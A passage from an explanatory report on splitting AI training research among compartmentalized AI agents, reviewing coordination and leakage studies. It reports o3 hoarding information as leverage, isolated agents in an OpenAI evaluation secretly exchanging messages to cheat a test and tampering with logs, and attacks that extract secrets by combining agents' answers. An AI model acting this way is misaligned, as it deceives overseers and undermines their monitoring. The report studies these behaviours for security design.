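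Teams often organized themselves sensibly. When they had to find the largest number, nearly all the agents sent their results to a single agent, which is the most efficient arrangement. On global tasks, though, having such a leader made the results worse because the leader had too much data to process. An orchestrator could therefore become both a bottleneck and the agent with the most information to leak.

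Sun and colleagues tested whether the difficulty was understanding two partial views or working with a partner. They gave a single agent both views without merging them. On the spatial puzzles, the average score was 0.748 for a single agent with a merged view, 0.699 for a single agent with two separate views, and 0.426 for a pair of agents. Having to combine the views lowered a single agent's score only slightly, and dividing the work between two agents accounted for between 80% and 86% of the total drop in each group of puzzles.

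The researchers traced the loss to four errors. Agents made claims that neither agent's view supported, didn't ask their partner for missing facts, didn't write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, or accepted a proposal without checking it. Two thirds of failed attempts involved at least two of these errors. In one maze, two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first move and then declared the puzzle finished.

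In another case, more relevant to compartments, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to plan a route through a street map, and only one of them could see the walls. The copy that could see them swapped the rows and columns and reported several walls in the wrong places. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the error ended up in the route they agreed on. The partner could have asked to see the original map, but a need-to-know rule might have forbidden that and left it no way to check.

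### Agents that kept information back

A team also loses information if its members choose not to share it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, April 2026) describes a game in which agents had no reason to withhold information. Ten copies of a model each worked on two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information that other agents often held. A public directory showed which agent had each piece. Requests and replies were free, and every agent was instructed to maximize the group's total revenue.

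A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Of the AI models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 79% as many tasks as the program. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, and the smaller, older o3-mini 50%.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of perfect play, so it clearly could ask for information and finish tasks. It reached only 15% when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such statements.

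The evidence that o3-mini withheld information is weaker than the evidence that o3 did. Although o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, it reached only 17% of perfect play when software made the requests. It may have withheld information then, but the automatic requests, which went out every round, may also have overwhelmed it.

An agent that hoards information creates an unplanned compartment. A need-to-know rule could make the hoarding harder to notice, because an agent that withholds information out of self-interest would look much like one following the rule.

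### Whether stronger models coordinate better

Sun and colleagues found that more capable models lost less. Yadav and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its results in their game (a correlation of 0.16). But they tested only eight models, so the true relationship could be fairly strong in either direction.

In *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, March 2026), three agents, called directors, each saw one side of a target structure made of colored blocks. They sent instructions to a fourth agent, the builder, which couldn't see the target. The builder was always GPT-4o mini, and it chose from a list of up to five moves that software had checked in advance. Each team tried to build 20 structures, with 20 turns for each.

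Seven proprietary models averaged 0.387 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while eight open-weight models averaged 0.525. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.675, but Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, came second at 0.631. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.285.

The proprietary models did this even though the AI model that graded the messages rated theirs higher. Nath and colleagues think this happened because directors who made good use of their own view noticed more errors and asked the builder to remove more blocks. Three directors could each want a different correction, but the builder could make only one move per turn. Teams that spent many turns on removals made little progress. Human specialists could have the same problem if each insisted on fixing their own part and nobody had the authority to set priorities.

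This explanation rests on correlations across 15 models. The builder's list of checked moves also gave it help that a real team wouldn't have. Because the main results compare models with each other, not with a single director who could see every side, they don't show how much dividing the information reduced performance.

The results are less contradictory than they look because the tasks differed. Sun and colleagues' pairs had to agree on a single answer, so an agent gained nothing by outdoing its partner. In Yadav and colleagues' game, each agent had its own tasks and revenue, which may have led some models to compete. In the block-building test, the directors had to decide whose correction should come first. More capable agents seem better at combining facts, but they won't necessarily share them or agree on what to do next.

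### What reduced the loss

Sun and colleagues added four instructions to the agents' prompts, one for each omission. Each agent had to give the source of every number, ask its partner at least one specific question, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute a proposed answer before either agent could finish. The instructions together recovered about 38% of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. At that rate, a pair that had lost 28% would still lose about 17%.

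The most useful instruction was to recompute in spatial puzzles, to give sources in puzzles about relationships, and to ask questions in scheduling puzzles. The agents improved while exchanging slightly fewer messages, but they wrote about 43% more text.

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to their game. One was an explicit procedure: ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for, and submit a task as soon as you can. Another was a bonus for each piece of information sent, worth 10% of the payment for a task. The last was limited visibility, which hid other agents' revenue, public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes. The table gives the change in completed tasks:

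| Model | Share of perfect play before any change | Explicit procedure | Bonus for sharing | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |
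| o3 | 16.9% | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which fits the idea that it had been withholding information, but it still reached only about 49% of perfect play. The explicit procedure helped every model and roughly doubled GPT-5 mini's output, to about 77% of perfect play.

Limited visibility helped most models, but it is not much like compartmentalization, because it hid scores and notes but let the agents exchange any information they needed for their tasks. Claude Sonnet 4's 15% decline suggests that some agents use general news about a project to coordinate, even when their tasks don't require it. A strict need-to-know rule would usually hide that news too.

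The communication method also affected success, but its effect depended on the model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 40% of the time when agents sent every message to the whole team and 32% when they used shared files. GPT-OSS-120B did best when agents wrote to each other individually. A company would have to test its own model before choosing a method.

Using a stronger model for one agent also helps, but not enough to make up for a weak partner. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 paired with GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, scored between 0.71 and 0.76, depending on which started. Two copies of the small model scored 0.35, and two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93. If a company gives the less demanding parts of a divided project to cheap models, the weaker models could harm the results more than dividing the project did.

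### Which models the tests cover

| Test | Team | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2 to 100 agents | DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B |
| Sun and colleagues | 2 agents | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and nano, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4, Qwen3-8B |
| Yadav and colleagues | 10 agents | o3, o3-mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 |
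| Nath and colleagues | 3 directors and a builder | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5 (four sizes), Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite |

None of the four papers has results for the leading models of autumn 2026. The largest losses come from the test with the fewest models. Liu and colleagues used only open-weight models in that test because of the cost of proprietary ones. Newer models would probably do better on the computing tasks and the puzzles, where ability seems to help, but the other two tests give less reason to expect improvement.

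### Sharing that a rule would forbid

The most important limit of these tests is that the agents were allowed to tell each other everything, as were the students in the hidden-profile experiments. The experiments by Boudreau and Lakhani and by Bernstein and his colleagues restricted communication but gave every participant the whole problem. None of these experiments both divided the information and forbade sharing some of it, as a need-to-know rule does.

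The tests of AI agents therefore measure how well a team combines divided information. In Liu and colleagues' tasks, every agent had to give the complete answer. A compartmentalized project has nearly the opposite aim, because it should succeed without most of its agents ever learning all the information.

Some of the remedies would defeat the purpose of compartmentalization. When two agents write out the combined facts from both views, each ends up with everything. The explicit procedure in Yadav and colleagues' game instructed agents to send whatever others asked for, and information spread steadily through the team. A compartmentalized team could still tell agents to give their sources, ask for a specific number or recompute their own part. Nobody has measured how much of the loss those instructions alone would recover.

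A need-to-know rule could do much more or much less harm than these tests suggest, depending on whether someone can identify the few facts that need to cross the boundary. Suppose one agent sees the left half of a maze, which contains the start, and another sees the right half, which contains the goal. The left agent lists the border squares it can reach from the start, and the right agent lists those from which it can reach the goal. Any square on both lists gives them a route, and neither agent has revealed its half. Exchanging lists might even work better than free conversation, since there is less to misunderstand.

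But if the only route crosses the border three times, the two lists will have no square in common, and the agents will wrongly conclude that there is no way through. To avoid this error, they would also have to report which border squares connect to each other within each half. Whoever wrote the rule would have to know in advance which facts mattered, as the porcelain teams did, and in research there may be nobody who knows that yet.

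An experiment could measure how much the rule reduces success by comparing one agent with all the information, a team that can share freely, and a team that can share only what the rule allows. Suppose they succeeded 80%, 60% and 45% of the time, respectively. The relative coordination cost, which is the fraction of the single agent's success rate that a team loses, would be 25% for the free team and 44% for the restricted one. The rule would account for the 19-percentage-point difference.

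The experimenter would also have to measure how much secrecy the rule provides, for example by giving an outsider everything one agent had seen and testing how much of the whole the outsider could reconstruct. If the outsider could reconstruct most of it from what one agent in the restricted team had seen, the company would have given up 15 successes in every 100 attempts for very little secrecy.

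## How AI agents differ from employees, and what that does to the comparison

AI developers already divide secrets among their employees. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company told people about each *compute multiplier* only if they needed to know. A compute multiplier is an innovation that makes training more efficient, which has the same effect as adding computing power. Very few people could therefore leak all of the multipliers, although more could leak one. Amodei said that a company of 1,000 people who all knew every secret would be guaranteed to have both a leaker and a spy.

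The worked example had the same structure, with five integrators who knew everything and 100 people who knew one part each. But Amodei added that some secrets are like "a one line equation". A company can hide such an equation from most of its staff, but it gains little by splitting it between two people.

Anthropic's more recent disclosures are about security in general. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus dated October 26, the company warned that people might seek jobs there under false identities and that outsiders might put pressure on employees, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also disclosed a delay of more than a month in pre-training a new model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*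 (2026) reports that the company used the time to strengthen its protection against theft of *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. It wanted to protect other intellectual property too, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Secrecy did delay the company's work, but outsiders can't tell how much of the delay, if any, came from restricting what employees knew. Compartments also can't do much to protect weights, because a thief who has them can use the model without knowing how it was made.

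OpenAI calls its version *information tenting*. The Financial Times reported on it in July 2025, and McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* summarizes it as a limit on which employees could see sensitive algorithms and discuss projects in shared spaces. For o1, an earlier model, OpenAI included only designated team members, Gülen's *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (2025) reports. The company also vetted staff more closely. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) cites unnamed sources who said these changes sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers. Tenting would not have prevented such training, since anyone who can use a product can collect its answers. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular breach.

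The rules reported at Google DeepMind in April 2025 mostly limited what outsiders could learn. Researchers had to wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to a Financial Times article quoted by Slashdot. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reported that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web (2025) that this ended an era of openness in AI research. These rules don't show whether DeepMind's teams could see each other's work.

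### A training recipe in four parts

Suppose a developer has four agents design the training of a new model and wants no single instance to see the complete recipe:

- The data agent chooses the *data mixture*, the proportions of web pages, books, code and other text.
- The architecture agent designs the size and internal layout of the model.
- The optimizer agent controls how training adjusts the weights, including the *learning rate*, which is the size of each adjustment.
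- The post-training agent plans the later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions.

They work under an orchestrator. The roles in such a project have fairly close counterparts in a chip factory:

| In the AI project | In a chip factory | What it needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four agents | Module engineer | Its own settings and a few facts about the other parts |
| Orchestrator | Process integration engineer and yield engineer | A target for each part and the results of test runs |
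| Provider of computers, tools and logs | Equipment maker | Whatever passes through its systems |

The four agents need to exchange some facts. For example, larger models usually need a lower learning rate, so the optimizer agent has to know roughly how large the model is, but not how the architecture agent arranged the layers. An ordinary program can then merge the four sets of settings and start training, so no agent has to read the whole recipe to use it.

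It is harder to find out why a run went badly. Suppose a new model writes poor code after the data agent cut the share of code in the training data from 15% to 5% and the post-training agent started rewarding short answers. Either change might be responsible, or the two might cause the problem only in combination.

The orchestrator could label the changes A and B, without knowing what they were, and order four small test runs: with neither change, only A, only B, and both. But ten changes would have 1,024 combinations. Even if the orchestrator assumed that only two changes were involved, it would have 45 pairs to consider. An integrator who could read the changes would probably start with the two that affected code. Secrecy therefore means that finding a fault can take more test runs, though a developer with spare computing power might accept that.

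### Loyalty and memory

Keeping employees from joining rivals can be expensive. DeepMind reportedly put some departing employees on paid leave for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Agents don't need salaries or promotions to keep them from leaving for a rival. A developer can end an agent's session and start a new one that remembers nothing, and it doesn't have to worry that agents will resign because they are tired of restricted access.

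This reduces the drawbacks of dividing the work, but it removes only one reason for leaks. An outsider may be able to trick an agent into revealing what it knows, and higher pay or the threat of dismissal would not prevent that. Agents can also fail to cooperate even though they have no careers to protect. In the game that Yadav and colleagues studied, o3 withheld information from copies of itself.

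Agents' lack of memory is a larger advantage. Samsung could not make Park forget its process plan, but a developer can show an orchestrator all four parts of a recipe for an hour and then restart it. If the orchestrator needs the whole recipe for one hour a week, an intruder who breaks in at a random time has a 1 in 168 chance of finding it there. The protection would be weaker against an intruder who could wait for that hour.

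Forgetting also slows research, because a new instance that doesn't know what its predecessors tried will repeat their failures. If the developer keeps notes for new instances, someone could steal those notes, which may contain most of the recipe after a few months. A developer that trained its next model on the agents' transcripts would also risk putting all four parts into one set of weights. Restarting therefore works best for routine tasks that need little history, such as checking that a training run is stable.

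### Copies that fail together

The worked example's assumption that leaks are independent is much less safe when the agents are copies of one model, because a trick that works on one copy will often work on the others.

Suppose each of the four agents has a 1% chance of giving away its part. If the leaks are independent, the chance that all four parts leak is one in 100 million. But if a tenth of each agent's risk comes from a trick that works on every copy, the chance of a full leak rises to about one in 1,000, or 100,000 times higher. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared weakness, so dividing the recipe into more parts would barely reduce it.

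Copies may also cooperate in ways that the developer did not intend. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to assemble a recipe, so we can't use the incident to estimate how often a divided project would leak, but it is a good reason to check that the agents are actually isolated.

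The developer could use four different models to make a shared weakness less likely. But any company it rented a model from would become a supplier that handled part of the recipe. The weakest of the four might also hold back the rest, as a small model did when Sun and colleagues paired it with GPT-5.

One benefit of similarity is that a developer can test one copy of an agent against thousands of known tricks before the project begins and learn something about all the copies. An employer can't test one new engineer's loyalty that way and apply the result to the whole department.

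### What logs can catch

A developer can record every file an agent opens and every message it sends. Unlike Park, an agent can't keep a private notebook if everything it writes passes through software the developer controls. The developer can also check a message before delivering it.

Logging is therefore the difference that most clearly favors agents, but only if they can't alter the records. In the OpenAI incident, the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to trick the scorer, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026) of the investigation. The developer should keep the logs on a system that the agents can't write to directly.

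Together, the logs of all four agents also contain the recipe. An AI system that reads all of them to look for suspicious behavior is therefore an integrator. An outside company that stores them is a supplier with access to the whole recipe, which is worse than a data contractor that holds documents about only some of the parts.

A similar problem arises when agents share a record. *PRISM* (2026) describes a chain of agents in which each adds its output to a shared text that later agents can read. If an early agent retrieves a secret and includes it in its output, every later agent can see the secret too. Enforcing a need-to-know rule would require giving each agent a separate record and passing on only selected facts, which means deciding in advance what the next agent will need.

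Even a complete log of what an agent read and wrote can't fully show what the agent could work out from that material.

### Guessing the missing parts

An AI model trained on thousands of published AI papers may be able to fill in parts of the recipe that nobody gave it. Some of this takes only simple arithmetic, such as applying the common rule of thumb that the number of operations needed to train a model is about six times its number of weights times the number of *tokens* (words and pieces of words) in its training text.

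Suppose the architecture agent knows that the model will have 70 billion weights and that the developer has budgeted 5.9 × 10²³ operations to train it. It can divide the budget by six times 70 billion to estimate that the model will be trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Even if the data agent keeps that number secret, the architecture agent can work it out from two facts it needs for its own work.

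It still doesn't know which texts the data agent chose or how it filtered them. A capable agent can generally guess a standard setting more easily than a long list of unusual choices. Such guessing makes the recipe's parts less complementary in Baldwin and Henkel's sense, since an agent or thief with one part can recover some of the value of the others. The effect should grow as models improve, and it counts against dividing the work.

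Telling an agent to keep a secret is an even weaker safeguard. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's ordinary answers carried some information about a secret even when the model correctly refused to reveal it. A developer that doesn't want the post-training agent to reveal the data mixture should therefore not give it the data mixture, which is an argument for strict need-to-know rules.

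### Harmless fragments that combine

A hidden fact can also be guessed by combining several agents' answers. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, uses the term *inference* when a hidden fact is worked out from a single response and *composition* when it is worked out from two or more.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested what can be inferred by combining agents' answers in 119 invented scenarios. In one, an agent could match customer numbers to names, another had records of each customer's purchases, and a third had records of insurance claims. Together, their answers revealed that a man named John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and was probably worried about his heart, which no agent could have worked out alone.

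An attacking agent questioned the others one at a time. The researchers also included legitimate requests that needed the same kind of combination, so that they could measure how much useful work each defense would block. These were three of the defenses:

- *Basic reasoning*: each agent reasons step by step before answering.
- *Considering intent*: each agent also estimates what the questioner already knows and wants to find out.
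- *Voting*: the agents share a record of past questions and answers, and refuse if any of them votes to block.

Each cell below gives the share of attacks that failed completely, followed by the share of legitimate requests that succeeded.

| Defending model | Basic reasoning | Considering intent | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% / 68.9% | 88.8% / 57.1% | 86.5% / 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% / 65.9% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 89.9% / 69.7% |
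| GPT-5 | 70.5% / 63.6% | 94.2% / 61.6% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Considering intent stopped most attacks, but it lowered the share of legitimate requests Gemini allowed by 13 percentage points. Voting was a better compromise for Gemini and Qwen. Gemini with voting had the best overall result. It blocked the attack and allowed the matching legitimate request in 61.8% of pairs, but got at least one of the two wrong in the other 38%.

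The attacker had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers gave it a correct plan for whom to ask and what to ask. Patil and colleagues therefore describe their leak rates as roughly an upper bound. But the defenses may work less well in a training project, where the purpose of the work is to combine the parts and a legitimate request can look much like an attack. Voting would also undermine the compartments, because each agent would see the others' answers.

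*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found a much lower risk, with no confirmed case in 179,098 tests of whether someone could reconstruct a withheld fact. Of these tests, 172,949 combined two agents' views to see if together they revealed something that neither agent had. A first check flagged 503 of these pairs, but 443 contained no evidence of the true value, and in the other 60 one of the agents already had it. Secrets did spread once an agent had stated them openly.

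The two results are compatible because Patil and colleagues designed every scenario so that the pieces would fit together, while most of the pairs in the later study probably had no useful connection. Like the designed scenarios, a training recipe has parts that must fit together, but it also contains thousands of details that no combination of harmless answers would reveal. Neither study used a training recipe, so neither can show how much of one an attacker would recover.

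Information can also accumulate from one agent to the next without anyone asking for it. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) formalizes how this happens when each agent works from the previous one's output. Suppose the data agent adds a lot of Japanese text, and the architecture agent then gives the model a larger vocabulary with many Japanese words. The post-training agent can infer from the vocabulary what the data agent added, although neither of the other agents disclosed it.

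### Paying twice for the same experiment

If two agents unknowingly do the same work, the developer pays for computation instead of salaries. This is probably much cheaper for reading or writing, but the saving may be small for experiments.

Suppose an engineer's day costs $800, an agent can do the same work for $50 of computation, and the experiment needs 64 chips for 24 hours at $3 an hour each. The chips cost $4,608 either way, so a duplicate experiment costs about $5,400 with the engineer and $4,660 with the agent, only 14% less. Agents can also start experiments around the clock, so they could easily produce more duplicates than a human team would. Duplicating a full training run, which Anthropic said can take weeks or months, would cost far more.

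Unlike a firm with separated engineers, a developer using separated AI agents can detect some repeated experiments automatically. A program can compare the settings of each proposed experiment with those of all earlier ones and return the old result if they match. Neither agent has to see the other's notes, though the second would learn that somebody had already tried the idea, which is usually a small disclosure. The program would miss experiments that tested the same idea in different ways, and it would need access to every agent's settings. Giving that access to an ordinary program would be safer than giving it to another agent, because someone could persuade an agent to reveal what it had seen.

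### Whether agents make research easier to divide

There is a good case that partitioning suits agents better than employees for the parts of a project that the developer already understands. Agents can forget what they have seen, software can enforce the access rules, and nobody has to persuade a talented researcher to work behind a locked door. The developer can also create an integrator agent for one task and end its session afterward, whereas the people who fitted the iPhone's parts together at Apple kept that knowledge for the rest of their careers.

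The opposing view is that research is too interdependent to divide. In Liu and colleagues' tests, dividing information did the most harm on the most interdependent tasks, even though the agents could share anything they had. For example, a new architecture might change which data is useful, and the new data might need a different learning rate. Nobody can list the necessary exchanges in advance if the purpose of the research is to discover how the parts affect each other. The advantages of agents don't solve this, because an agent that forgets easily and follows rules perfectly can still lack information it needs.

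Both views can be right about different stages of the same project. A developer could let one group of agents see everything while they search for a new method, then divide the work once the method is stable, as chipmakers do. But the most valuable secrets appear during the search, so that group would need the strongest protection. If the developer doesn't trust its agents with the whole method, it can use human integrators instead. They would be slower and would bring back the risk that employees remember what they have seen and take it to a rival.

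The disagreement depends mainly on how often someone has to read two parts of a recipe together to make progress. An AI developer could measure this more easily than Apple or Samsung could. It could give a past research problem to an unrestricted team of agents and a restricted one, and record each time the restricted team had to ask an integrator for help. A firm could not run that comparison with the same employees, because they would remember the first attempt.
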